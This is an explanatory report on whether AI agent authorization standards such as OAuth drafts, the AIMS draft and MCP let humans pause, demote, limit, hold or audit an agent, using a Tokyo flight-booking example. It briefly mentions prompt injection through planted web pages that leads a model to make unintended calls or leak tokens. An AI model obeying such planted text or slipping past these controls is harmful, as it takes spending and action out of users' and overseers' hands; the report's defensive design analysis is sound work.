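# Human oversight controls missing from AI agent authorization protocols

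## What does an agent authorization protocol do, and what would human oversight ask of it?

An agent authorization protocol is a set of rules that online services use to decide what an AI agent may do with them, on whose behalf and for how long. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out on other systems, such as searching a mailbox, updating a customer record or paying for a ticket. Those systems often belong to several companies, so they need a common way to recognise the agent's authority. Designers have mostly turned to OAuth, the existing protocol behind the web pages where people allow one application to use their account with another. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that an agent calling outside services is essentially a client application, and that established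 OAuth practice is the place to start. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, take the same approach, describing how to apply existing standards rather than proposing a new protocol.

Human oversight requires more than permission at the start. The person responsible for an agent may want to stop it for an hour, take away one of its powers, limit what it passes to other agents, make it wait for a decision, or find out afterwards which human decision authorised a card charge. This overseer may be the user, the company that runs the agent, or a supervisor. The principal is the person or organisation whose authority the agent uses. The overseer and principal are often the same, but an employee's agent may well have the employer as its principal and a manager as its overseer.

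### One exchange in OAuth

OAuth comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), the charter of the IETF working group that maintains OAuth, describes it as a delegation protocol that lets users grant an outside application limited access to their resources without sharing their long-term credentials. The older practice was to give the application the user's password, which let it do everything the user could. The user could shut it out only by changing the password, which also shut out every other application that used it.

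Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, the current draft of the protocol, give the example of a financial management service that needs a customer's transaction history from a bank. In its usual form the exchange runs like this:

1. The service, which is the client, sends the customer's browser to the bank's authorization server with a request that names the access it wants.
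2. The customer logs in there and agrees. The client never sees the password.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived code, and the client exchanges the code for an access token.
4. The client presents the access token to the bank's resource server, which holds the transactions.
5. The resource server checks the token and, if it is valid, returns the transactions.

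A person can take part in step 2 but doesn't have to, and the exchange can run between machines after that. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the published standard that the draft would replace, lets the authorization server decide by asking the resource owner or by other means, so a company's policy can replace the person's click. It also recommends that the code in step 3 expire within ten minutes.

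### What a token contains

Some access tokens are meaningless strings that the resource server looks up. Others carry their contents with them under a signature, and Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, standardised a format for these. Decoded, a token for the bank exchange might hold the following claims, which are named statements. (Plain names stand in for the web addresses that a real token would use.)

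```
{
  "iss": "bank-login",
  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "client_id": "budget-service",
  "aud": "bank-transactions",
  "scope": "transactions.read",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796468400,
  "jti": "a91f03"
}
```

The subject, `sub`, is the customer whose authority the token carries, and `client_id` identifies the application that uses it. The audience, `aud`, is the resource server the token is meant for, and any other server must reject it. The scope specifies the kind of access permitted, here reading transactions. The expiry, `exp`, is a time in seconds since the start of 1970, and this token is valid from 10:00 to 11:00 UTC on 5 December 2026. The remaining claims give the issuer, the time of issue and a unique identifier for the token. Bertocci makes all of these claims mandatory except the scope, which a token should include whenever the client requested one.

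On receiving such a token, the resource server must confirm its type, issuer, audience, signature and expiry, which it can do using the authorization server's published keys, without contacting that server. Hardt and colleagues consider this simpler because the authorization server evaluates policy once, when it creates the token, and the resource servers have no policies to keep in sync. The drawback for an overseer is that a token issued at 10:00 cannot reflect a decision made at 10:05, and a resource server that checks only the token will keep accepting it until it expires at 11:00. The resource server can instead check each token with the authorization server, but this procedure, called introspection, is an optional extension.

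How long the gap lasts depends on the lifetime of the token. The token in Hardt's sample response lasts an hour. The sample token in Bertocci's profile lasts about 245 days, which is surely an accident of the example, but the format allows it. Hardt and colleagues expect tokens to be short-lived, so that a stolen one does little damage. But the client's authority can outlast a short-lived token, because the client may also hold a refresh token, which it presents to the authorization server to obtain new access tokens. The underlying permission, which persists from one token to the next, is called the grant.

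### Authentication, authorization and enforcement

Authentication establishes who is calling. South points out that with an agent, this means identifying both the agent software and the human who delegated to it. Authorization determines whether that caller may take a particular action. OAuth handles authorization. Hardt and colleagues state that it is not an authentication protocol, and they refer readers who need to verify users to OpenID Connect, a separate standard built on top of it. Enforcement means blocking an unauthorized call before it takes effect, and the component that can do this is called an enforcement point. In the bank exchange, the resource server is the enforcement point.

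The distinction matters more for agents than for ordinary applications, because a language model also produces what looks like a decision. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) insist in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that a model only proposes a call and that an independent component must allow or refuse it. An instruction in the agent's prompt to ask before paying is therefore not an enforcement point. The model may fail to follow it, for instance after reading a web page where an attacker has planted contrary instructions.

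The application that runs an agent is a reasonable place for oversight because it has information about the task and can show the user an approval button. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off: a check close to the model has more of the context but less power to stop a call, since an agent may reach the tool by another path, while a check at the resource guards the boundary but often has little information beyond a valid credential. The argument for oversight in the protocol is that a pause button in one company's application doesn't stop a sub-agent at another company from working with whatever token it holds. Approval buttons in applications are worth having, but a payment service can't rely on them.

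### How an agent strains the model

The budgeting service in the bank example uses its token for one predictable purpose. Its developers decided in advance which requests it would make, and the customer who agrees in step 2 has a fair idea of what will follow. An agent's use of a token is less predictable in several ways.

An agent may act long after the user has consented. South judges that OAuth works well when the user is present and everything happens inside one organisation, but that it may fall short when agents work asynchronously or across organisations. A long task can outlast its first access token, which the agent then renews without needing a human. Surapani and colleagues add that authority can become outdated before the token expires. The user may have changed the instructions, or the task may be finished, and a call that was proper at the start of a job may be improper later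 on.

An agent also chooses its own calls. South observes that button clicks and form entries in older software record fairly clearly what the user wanted, whereas people give agents material such as a forwarded email thread, or a scanned invoice with a spoken instruction. The agent has to work out from this what the user has authorised. The scope in its token helps little, since OAuth defines no scope values and leaves each authorization server to define its own. A scope such as `email.send` doesn't identify the recipient or the task, so it covers both the message the user had in mind and a message to a stranger that a hostile document suggested.

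An agent may also split a job among sub-agents, each with its own tools and perhaps its own operator. Each sub-agent may need its own token, which it can get through extensions such as token exchange (swapping one token for another). South warns that these chains lack clear mechanisms for attenuation, the rule that an agent passes on authority no broader than it received. The service at the end of the chain may be able to authenticate the sub-agent but not identify the user it works for. The IETF recognised the difficulty in 2026, when it rechartered the OAuth group to add work on agents that act for users, including agents that cross organisational boundaries.

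### A flight to Tokyo

A single booking, adapted from an example by Surapani and colleagues, can test all five controls. A user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday for no more than $1,500. This agent, the orchestrator, passes the job to a booking sub-agent with two tools, one for flight search and one for payment. The sub-agent finds a fare of $847. Three minutes into the session, it calls the payment tool with the amount, the user's stored card and the airline as payee.

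In OAuth's terms, the user is the principal, the two agents are clients and the payment service is the resource server. The fare is well under the cap and there has been no attack. This makes the example a fair test, because an overseer may have good reason to step in even when every credential is valid.

### Five controls

**Pause** suspends an agent's authority so that the same authority can resume later. Suppose the user learns, just before the payment, that the meeting in Tokyo may move. The user pauses the booking, and the payment service refuses the sub-agent's call. Two hours later the date is confirmed, the user lifts the pause, and the sub-agent pays under the original cap without the user having to consent again.

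The existing control closest to a pause is revocation, which is final. Hardt and colleagues explain that once an authorization server has revoked a refresh token, the client can obtain new tokens only by starting a new OAuth flow. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, 2026), a draft format in which an issuer publishes the state of many tokens at once, marks revoked tokens INVALID and temporarily invalid ones SUSPENDED. An overseer who can only revoke will hesitate to act on a mere doubt, because a mistaken stop ends the grant and perhaps the task.

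**Scoped demotion** removes part of an agent's authority during a task and leaves the rest in place. In the booking, the user might withdraw the sub-agent's permission to pay but let it keep searching for fares. Demotion differs from expiry because the overseer can end one permission at any time, while expiry ends everything in the token at a time the authorization server set when issuing it. It also differs from the narrowing that OAuth already allows, in which a client uses its refresh token to request an access token with fewer scopes. The client makes that request, not the overseer, and an older, broader token stays valid until it expires.

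A **delegation limit** is an enforceable bound on what authority an agent may pass to other agents, how many levels down that authority may go, or how much of it the recipients may use in total. The user might let the orchestrator appoint a booking sub-agent but forbid that sub-agent to appoint another. Attenuation covers only part of this. Suppose the orchestrator appoints two booking sub-agents and gives each the full 1,500-dollar cap. This satisfies the rule of attenuation, because neither has received more than the orchestrator had. If each then buys an 847-dollar ticket, both payments pass and the user has spent 1,694 dollars. Only a limit on total use would have blocked the second payment, and enforcing one requires some component to track spending across both sub-agents.

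**Human escalation** holds an action until a designated human has decided on it. The payment service, or an enforcement point in front of it, would hold the 847-dollar charge until the user approved or rejected it. The initial consent doesn't provide this, because the user agreed to some flight under 1,500 dollars before the agent had chosen an airline or departure time. Surapani and colleagues argue that a consent screen at the start does not by itself give anyone the power to intervene. A spending cap doesn't provide escalation either, because the payment service would reject a 1,600-dollar fare without asking anyone.

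Escalation is also the control most easily ruined by overuse. South foresees users facing thousands of authorization requests and approving them by reflex. Surapani and colleagues would reserve prompts for consequential actions. To help the user judge the request, each prompt would show the operation, its arguments and the sources that influenced it, and let the user approve once, edit, narrow or refuse. A protocol could reasonably leave it to policy to decide which calls need a prompt, but it can supply the means to hold a call and return the user's answer.

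**Audit binding** is a verifiable link between an action, the authority it used and the human decision behind that authority. An ordinary log at the payment service would show which token paid an airline 847 dollars and when. But the service's operator can alter that log, and even an honest entry may identify only the sub-agent. Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that pass every check but can't be traced to a task that a human authorised. With audit binding, the user or a bank settling a dispute could trace the charge from the sub-agent through the orchestrator to the original request, and verify each link without relying on the operator.

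A signature on any such record shows that the holder of a key authorised something, but it cannot show that the user understood or wanted this particular flight, because a model's reasoning comes between the request and the payment. A fair test of audit binding therefore requires a record of the human decision, but not proof of what the user intended.

Each definition yields a question that one can put to a specification and answer yes or no.

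| Control | Test |
|---|---|
| Pause | Can an overseer suspend an agent's authority, so that its calls fail, and later restore the same authority without a new grant? |
| Scoped demotion | Can an overseer remove one permission during a task, so that calls needing it fail before the token expires while other calls still succeed? |
| Delegation limit | Can a principal bound the content, depth or total use of delegated authority, with a component other than the delegating agent enforcing the bound? |
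| Human escalation | Can an enforcement point hold a particular call until a designated human approves or refuses that call? |
| Audit binding | Can an outsider verify, from the record of one action, which authority the agent used and which human decision created it? |

The delegation question has three parts, and a text may well pass on depth and fail on total use.

### Four verdicts

Four verdicts are more useful than a yes or no, which would group very different texts together. A control is *specified* if the text requires it and defines the format of the messages or claims that carry it, so that products from companies with no prior arrangement can work together. Many OAuth extensions are optional, and these should be judged by what they require of those who adopt them.

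A control is *assemblable* if the text does not provide it but an implementer could build it by combining existing standards. However, two companies can combine the same standards in different ways, and then one company's systems will not recognize a pause issued by the other.

*Advised* means that a text recommends a control but gives no format for it. For example, a text might say that agents should obtain confirmation before high-risk payments but not define the message for that confirmation, so a developer who follows the advice has to invent one.

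A control is *absent* from a text that has no way to express it. Products may still have the control, since a vendor can offer a pause button that no specification mentions. If pause were absent from every standard the payment service follows, the user in the booking example could still shut the agent down or call the bank, but would have no standard way to tell the payment service to hold the 847 dollars.

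## Which agent authorization specifications exist, and what standing does each have?

The payment service in the Tokyo booking could follow any of several dozen agent authorization documents, but few of them have much standing. A customer can reasonably expect a service to support a published standard, but not a draft that a handful of engineers posted in July and may abandon in January. An oversight control in such a draft is only a proposal, however firmly worded.

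### How a proposal becomes a standard

The IETF publishes its finished documents as RFCs, a numbered series whose texts never change after publication. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless its authors post a new version. A working group may adopt the draft and then decides what goes into it. An adopted draft goes through a last call for objections within the group, a review by an area director (a senior IETF official) and approval by the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG). A draft's file name usually shows whether a group has adopted it, since the names of adopted drafts begin with `draft-ietf` and those of individual drafts normally include an author's surname. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, warns that discussion in a working group does not by itself make a proposal an accepted standard.

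Drafts and RFCs use the same capitalised keywords: MUST for an obligation, SHOULD for a recommendation that an implementer needs a good reason to ignore, and MAY for an option. But a MUST in an individual draft obliges only those who choose to follow the draft.

The RFCs are the settled specifications. They include OAuth 2.0, Bertocci's token format, token exchange and Rich Authorization Requests. Rich Authorization Requests is an extension that lets a client describe the access it wants in detail, such as an amount and a payee, whereas a scope gives only a label. All four predate the current interest in agents. OAuth 2.1 is still a working-group draft, and *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists it at version 15, dated 2 March 2026.

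Individual drafts are far more numerous. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed a way for a user to authorize a named agent. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions, and *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) addresses audit. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) points out that two unrelated proposals are both called AAuth. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's AAuth would extend OAuth, while Dick Hardt's is a separate protocol and now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. Rosenberg also worked on CHEQ, a proposal for human confirmation of an agent's actions.

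Some influential specifications come from outside the IETF. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. The OpenID Foundation publishes CIBA, which lets a client request a user's approval on a separate device, and Shared Signals, a format for security alerts between companies. A specification can spread widely without ever being an IETF document, as MCP has.

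| Specification | Date | Authors' organisations | Status in December 2026 | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | October 2012 | Microsoft | RFC 6749 | Grants, tokens and scopes |
| Token exchange | January 2020 | Microsoft, Ping Identity, Yubico, Visa | RFC 8693 | Swapping one token for another |
| JWT access tokens | October 2021 | Auth0 | RFC 9068 | Claims inside a token |
| Rich Authorization Requests | May 2023 | yes.com, Bespoke Engineering, Ping Identity | RFC 9396 | Detailed descriptions of access |
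| OAuth 2.1 | March 2026 | Hellō, Okta, SPRIND | OAuth group draft, due at the IESG this month | Revised core of OAuth |
| Transaction tokens | Due December 2026 | OAuth group | OAuth group draft, due at the IESG this month | Authority for one transaction within a service |
| WIMSE workload credentials | May 2026 | WIMSE group | WIMSE group draft, in last call in July | Proof of a program's identity |
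| Kasselman and colleagues, now called AIMS | July 2026, adopted by September | Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI, Okta | WIMSE group draft | Agent identity and authorization, from existing parts |
| Thilina and Dissanayaka | August 2025 | WSO2 | Individual draft, expired February 2026 | User's consent to a named agent |
| Liu and colleagues | July 2026 | Alibaba, Cisco, Okta | Individual draft, valid to 7 January 2027 | Combination of OAuth extensions |
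| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | May 2026 | Ericsson, Fraunhofer SIT | Individual draft; May version valid to 19 November | Audit of agents |
| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | Under discussion, December 2026 | Five9, Bitwave | Individual draft | OAuth extension for agents |
| AAuth (Hardt) | Under discussion, December 2026 | Hellō | Individual draft, input to OpenID Foundation work | Separate protocol for agents |
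| MCP | 2024 onward | Anthropic, now a Linux Foundation project | Project specification | Agents' access to tools |
| A2A | 2025 onward | Google, now a Linux Foundation project | Project specification | Messages between agents |
| CIBA | 2021 | OpenID Foundation | Final specification | Approval on a separate device |
| Shared Signals | 2025 | OpenID Foundation | Final specification | Security alerts between companies |
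| SPIFFE | 2018 onward | Cloud Native Computing Foundation | Project specification | Identity of running software |

The AIMS draft is the only specification listed here that is both specific to agents and backed by an IETF working group. It relies heavily on workload identity, a field that developed around cloud computing.

### What workload identity contributes

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each workload, meaning a running piece of software such as a process or a container, a name and a short-lived credential. These replace the password that engineers traditionally gave a program to identify itself, for example when a payroll program calls a database, and that stayed in a configuration file for years. The name has a fixed form, and a booking agent's might be `spiffe://travel-company/booking-agent`. Here `travel-company` is the trust domain, the organisation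 or system that vouches for the name. Before issuing a credential, the SPIFFE software examines the program and its surroundings, such as which machine it runs on.

The IETF's WIMSE group is turning this approach into standards that work across platforms. Its remit, according to the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments*, includes a common architecture and tokens that programs use to authenticate to one another. The central format is the Workload Identity Token, a signed statement that ties a workload's name to a cryptographic key. The workload uses the matching private key to sign a small proof token for a particular request. A thief who copies the identity token but lacks the key can't produce the proof. An ordinary OAuth access token works for anyone who holds it unless the parties add similar protection.

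In June 2026 the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed seven active drafts from the group and no RFCs. Notes from the IETF session in Vienna that July show that one draft had reached its area director and the credentials draft was in last call. The target for finishing the credentials and proof-token drafts was before the November meeting. SPIFFE has already adopted the identity token, so the format is in use before it is published.

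In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) judged that only WIMSE and SPIFFE were production-ready among the five protocols they reviewed in April. They noted that these two cover identity but not authorization, and wrote that workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". Identity is still useful to an overseer, because the booking sub-agent's authority can be withdrawn only if the payment service can tell that agent from the others.

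At the July session, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the orchestrator that started them, so every request appears to come from the orchestrator. If an overseer asked a payment service to block a booking sub-agent, the service would have to either block the orchestrator too or block neither. Another participant replied that OAuth has ways to stop agents from sharing credentials, which work only if developers use them.

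### The AIMS draft, layer by layer

Kasselman and colleagues arrange agent security as a stack in which each layer relies on those below it. They call this stack an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which may be one product or several working together. The design builds on their definition of an agent as a workload that repeatedly queries a language model and calls tools until the model or the agent's own logic ends the loop. The agent is thus the program around the model. It holds the credentials, and the model MUST NOT have access to them, so a hostile web page can't trick the model into revealing a payment token.

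Not everyone in the WIMSE group accepted this starting point. One participant asked in July whether the draft could separate agents from workloads, and another opposed it because it conflated definitions. A further objection was that software holding only a client identifier and a secret may not be a workload at all. This objection has some force, because in a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organizations ran agents on shared API keys (fixed secrets that a program presents to a service) and only 21.9% treated agents as independent identities. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern, so their draft describes what companies ought to do rather than what most of them do now.

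The next layer is the identifier. Each agent MUST have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE name. It must stay the same for as long as the identity exists, because permissions and logs refer to it. This rule is complicated to apply because a company may run a thousand copies of one agent at once. Participants in the OAuth group's June meeting distinguished an identifier for an instance from one for a class of agents. If all the copies shared an identifier, an overseer who used it to stop one bad booking would stop every customer's booking.

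An agent's credential MUST bind its identifier to a cryptographic key and MUST include an expiration time. Software issues and renews these credentials automatically, and can re-examine the agent's code and environment at each renewal. Credentials SHOULD be short-lived, though Kasselman and colleagues set no maximum lifetime. They present short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation, since the issuer can decline to renew. This is convenient for operators, but an overseer must still wait for the current credential to expire, as with an access token.

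An agent with a credential can authenticate in two ways. The first is mutual TLS, in which both ends present certificates when the agent opens a connection. This gives strong assurance, but the assurance does not extend across a proxy that ends one connection and opens another, as proxies in large systems often do. The second is to sign each request. The signature remains intact through the proxy, but the receiving service must guard against an attacker who captures a signed request and resends it.

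The draft by Kasselman and colleagues uses OAuth for authorization, which sits above authentication. An agent starts from a "mission", the draft's term for a task stated in ordinary language. A planning step must then translate a mission such as "the cheapest flight to Tokyo under 1,500 dollars" into specific access requests. The draft leaves that translation out of scope, although a mistake there would give an agent the wrong authority even if every OAuth message were correct.

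When a user delegates authority to an agent, the agent acts as the OAuth client. It authenticates with its workload credential instead of the fixed secret that older clients used. In the resulting token, `sub` identifies the user and `client_id` identifies the agent, and resource servers MUST take both into account. An agent that isn't acting for a particular user can obtain a token in its own name.

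Two refinements cover requests that pass through several services or between companies. Inside a company, one request may pass through many small services, and an access token sent with it would be exposed at each one. The draft has the company exchange the access token for a transaction token, which is valid for one transaction and useless if someone changes the amount. Between companies, the agent exchanges its token for a signed grant and presents that to the other company's authorization server, which issues its own token.

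The upper layers cover monitoring, policy and compliance, and the draft also has provisions on user confirmation and audit records. Kasselman and colleagues leave the policy format open and advise against standardizing it in their framework, because policies depend heavily on local risks and rules. That choice is defensible, but it means two companies can both follow the draft and still have no shared way to write down a spending cap.

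The draft's standing has improved quickly. Kasselman and colleagues posted the first version in March 2026 with authors from four companies, and OpenAI and Okta had joined by July. Yaroslav Rosomakho of Zscaler then asked the WIMSE group to adopt it. Kasselman is one of the group's two chairs, according to the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page, and the other, Justin Richer, promised a call for adoption. The group had adopted the draft by 9 September, replacing it with `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. In April, Otsuka and colleagues had rated it an incomplete individual submission with its security sections unwritten. The July version has a security section, but it mostly refers readers to the specifications the draft builds on. That version sought only Informational status, so even as an RFC it would describe good practice without becoming a standard.

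### The on-behalf-of-user draft

In the AIMS draft the agent is itself the client. Many people, however, use agents inside an application, and the user then consents to the application without learning which agent will act. Thilina and Dissanayaka set out to name the agent separately. In the Tokyo booking their flow would run as follows:

1. The booking agent calls the payment service without a suitable token. The service refuses and indicates that it needs the user's authorization.
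2. The travel application, which is the client, sends the user's browser to the authorization server. Its request carries the usual OAuth parameters and one more, `requested_actor`, which identifies the booking agent.
3. The authorization server logs the user in and asks for consent on a page that names the booking agent as well as the application. If the user agrees, the server returns a code for that combination of user, application and agent.
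4. The application exchanges the code for an access token. With the code it sends an `actor_token`, a credential that proves the agent's identity.
5. The authorization server checks that this agent is the one the user approved, and then issues a token that names them both.

A shortened version of that token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "user-307",
  "act": { "sub": "booking-agent" },
  "client_id": "travel-app",
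  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "payments.create"
}
```

The `act` (actor) claim identifies whoever is using the user's authority. The payment service can therefore distinguish the booking agent from the travel application, and a different agent in the same application can't take over the user's consent. Thilina and Dissanayaka also see a benefit for audit, since the token records the path from user to agent. However, it doesn't record what the consent page displayed.

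Thilina and Dissanayaka last revised the draft on 25 August 2025, and it expired the following February without being adopted by any working group. A draft lapses whenever its authors stop renewing it, so expiry doesn't mean it was rejected. The question it raised remains open because current drafts put the agent's name in different places. If the payment service looks for the agent in `client_id`, where the AIMS draft puts it, but receives a token of the kind shown above, blocking that client would block the whole travel application and every other agent in it.

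### The Alibaba, Cisco and Okta integration draft

Liu and colleagues follow Thilina and Dissanayaka in using `act`, and fill it with the agent's workload identifier. Their `sub` must be the user's identifier at the service that the agent is calling, so that an airline recognises its own customer. Around this token they assemble six components:

- SPIFFE credentials authenticate the agent.
- A signed identity assertion tells the outside service's authorization server who the user is.
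- An interaction procedure obtains the user's consent.
- A policy states what the agent may do and under which conditions.
- A signed evidence record preserves what the user saw and how the user confirmed it.
- A delegation format covers transfers from one agent to another.

The most distinctive part is the policy, which is written in Rego, a language for access rules, and placed inside a Rich Authorization Request. One example policy allows an agent to add an item to a shopping cart only if the amount is 50 or less. A rule for the Tokyo booking could set the limit at 1,500 dollars and name an airline as payee. Scopes become optional and, if used, set only the outer limits of what the agent may do.

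The user first logs in with a home identity provider, such as an employer's login service, which gives the agent a signed statement of who the user is. The agent presents this statement to the outside service's authorization server, together with the policy it wants. If the server needs consent, it replies that interaction is necessary and supplies an address where the user reviews the request. Meanwhile, the agent keeps checking with the server whether the token is ready. Once it has the token, it calls the resource server, which checks the call against the policy. This check matters for oversight because it happens at an enforcement point, at the moment of action. But the agent's side submits the policy, so the limit depends on how well the server and the user review it.

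Liu and colleagues state that they define no new protocol mechanisms and only profile existing specifications. This is true of their own document, but it slightly overstates how much of the whole framework already existed. Two of the six components are OAuth working-group drafts. The other four, which cover consent, policy, evidence and delegation, are companion drafts that Liu and colleagues developed alongside the framework. These four matter most to an overseer, and a control that depends on them can't yet be built by combining existing standards.

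Companies may adopt the framework in stages. At the lowest level, an agent issues its own identity and uses tokens configured in advance. At the highest, it has an enterprise identity and obtains its authorization at run time. A vendor could therefore support the framework only at its lowest levels and offer an overseer very little.

### The OAuth group's overload and its new charter

The IETF's OAuth working group, which would have to judge most of these proposals, has been struggling to read them. According to *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher told the group's meeting on 1 June 2026 that 32 drafts on agents and delegation had appeared in the previous six months. The group had published 33 RFCs in its entire history up to November 2025. Fletcher had asked the AI model Claude to find and evaluate the drafts because there was too much for one person to read, and he wondered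 how many were AI-generated.

Fletcher sorted the 32 drafts into delegation, agent identity, discovery and transport, audit and compliance, and other. Seven dealt with delegation, and Fletcher asked whether the group should try to combine them. There was no separate category for human intervention, such as pausing an agent, reducing its powers during a task or making it wait for a person, though some drafts may cover these controls under another name. Fletcher called audit a gap and argued that OAuth needs a richer way to represent agents than `sub` and `act` provide.

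Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, one of the chairs, said that existing working-group documents would come before the many new proposals, and that each new proposal would need discussion on the mailing list and people willing to implement it. This is sensible, but it favours companies with products to ship, and a control that lets an overseer pause an agent may have no vendor backing it. Fletcher worried that a broader charter would achieve little if the same three people did all the work.

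The new IETF charter came after that meeting. It puts the work on agents under the heading "Complex Delegation" and allows new mechanisms as well as extensions, so the group has clear authority to standardize agent authorization. The charter sets no deadline for this work. Its three milestones are for a digital credential format, OAuth 2.1 and transaction tokens. Of the five controls, the charter names only token revocation, which it lists among OAuth's existing features.

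Even so, the group spent a good share of its time afterwards on agent topics. In July the IETF (2026) listed talks on gaps in agent authorization, on policy languages and on how to cluster the group's work. The group met online again in September and October and, Flanagan reports, examined whether old OAuth assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement.

### The agentproto session and what followed

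Some engineers made the case for a separate IETF working group on communication between agents at a "birds of a feather" session in Vienna on 23 July 2026. The IETF usually tests support for a new working group this way. The proposal, agentproto, covered long-lived sessions between agents, or between agents and tools. The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*, the engineers' request, says the work might require changes to OAuth and WIMSE and leaves those changes to the groups responsible for them.

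The draft IETF (2026) minutes, which co-chair Orie Steele compiled with an AI agent, record eight shows of hands. Participants favoured forming a group with the charter shown on screen by 154 to 51, but rejected the charter's initial scope by 124 to 38. They agreed by 158 to 30 that the IETF was the right place for the work. They were less sure about the deliverables, with 92 in favour, 58 against and 49 without an opinion. Although 137 people offered to write or review drafts, only 42 said they would implement the result. The counts are not binding, and one participant cautioned against reading a vote on whether a scope is correct as a vote on whether it is complete.

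Parts of the discussion came close to human oversight. The proponents described interactions that people might interrupt, modify, pause or resume, giving the example of a business trip on which the traveller cancels the hotel but keeps the flight. Richard Barnes thought this looked like a problem for applications rather than protocols, and noted that several basic internet protocols, including HTTP, have no pause and resume. Even if a protocol could pause a session, the sub-agent would keep its token and therefore its authority. Ted Hardie made a similar distinction, asking the room to keep a token that links work to a mission separate from one that authorizes an action. Suresh Krishnan, one of the presenters, said that rules on what an agent may do would be a matter for OAuth.

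Naveed Ihsanullah asked who would remain responsible for an agent after its sessions ended and its credentials expired, since an audit trail is of little use if it doesn't identify anyone responsible. Pamela Dingle said that sessions are easy to start but hard to revoke, especially when the agent is no longer available. Both wanted the charter debate to address these points.

The session ended without a charter. The area director confirmed there would be a new mailing list, and the chairs moved discussion of the disputed scope to it. Forkast reported that in the same week the IETF deferred a session on DAWN, which concerns how agents discover one another, and that DMSC, another agent-related proposal, quietly dropped out.

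The IETF met again in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. Flanagan's survey after that meeting shows that the field had not settled on one design. The WIMSE group was working on AIMS, while Rosenberg and White's AAuth remained a proposal to extend OAuth, alongside many other drafts from the OAuth community. Hardt's AAuth had found a venue at the OpenID Foundation. On 3 December, Shekh-Yusef (2026), in *Cal for adoption*, asked the OAuth group whether to adopt a setting that lets an authorization server announce that it requires DPoP, which ties a token to its holder's key. The setting would make stolen tokens harder to use, whether the client is an agent or a budgeting service, but it would give an overseer no new way to intervene.

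## What does the Model Context Protocol's authorization control?

The booking sub-agent would probably reach the payment service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agent applications use to call outside tools. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. No IETF draft is used nearly as much, so MCP's rules matter more to an overseer today.

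The current revision of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026. In November the project set 30 March 2027 as the target for the next one. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), Tabata counts six authorization changes in the July revision and judges that none introduces a fundamentally new concept. Most help OAuth clients and servers confirm that they are dealing with the right party.

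### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application the user works with, here the travel application. It runs the model and keeps the conversation. It also enforces consent requirements, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026). A server offers tools, such as one that makes a payment. For each server, the host creates a client, a connector that communicates only with that server. In OAuth terms, the MCP client is the client and the MCP server is the resource server.

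A tool call consists mainly of a tool's name and its arguments. The Tokyo payment might look like this, leaving out some routine fields:

```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "amount": 847,
      "currency": "USD",
      "payee": "airline",
      "card": "stored-card-1"
    }
  }
}
```

The access token travels separately, in a header of the HTTP request.

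### Where authorization is optional

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* page makes authorization "OPTIONAL". Remote servers that support it over HTTP SHOULD follow the OAuth rules. A local server, which runs on the user's own machine and exchanges text with the host through standard input and output (STDIO), SHOULD NOT follow them. Instead, it takes credentials such as an API key from its environment, for example from a settings file.

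This is reasonable for a program that already runs with the user's permissions, since a browser login would add little. But it leaves the overseer without an authorization server. To stop a local payment tool, the user has to shut down the program or cancel the key with the payment company, and cancelling the key also cuts off anything else that uses it.

### From refusal to access token

With a remote payment server, the flow runs in this order:

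1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses with HTTP status 401, usually adding the address of a document that describes the server.
2. The client fetches that document, which names at least one authorization server, and then fetches the authorization server's own description. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) page requires the client to reject a description that gives the wrong issuer, so that an attacker can't pose as the payment company's login service.
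3. The client identifies itself. It can use a web address as its client ID, and the authorization server reads the application's name from the document at that address. The two companies need no earlier relationship.
4. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server. The user logs in, sees a consent page with the application's name and approves.
5. The client exchanges the resulting code for an access token. It MUST name the payment server as the target, both here and in the request that opened the consent page.
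6. The client sends the token with every HTTP request. Each time, the payment server MUST check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this server.

Companies that already have a relationship can register the client in advance. The client can still register itself automatically, but the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) marks this older method as deprecated.

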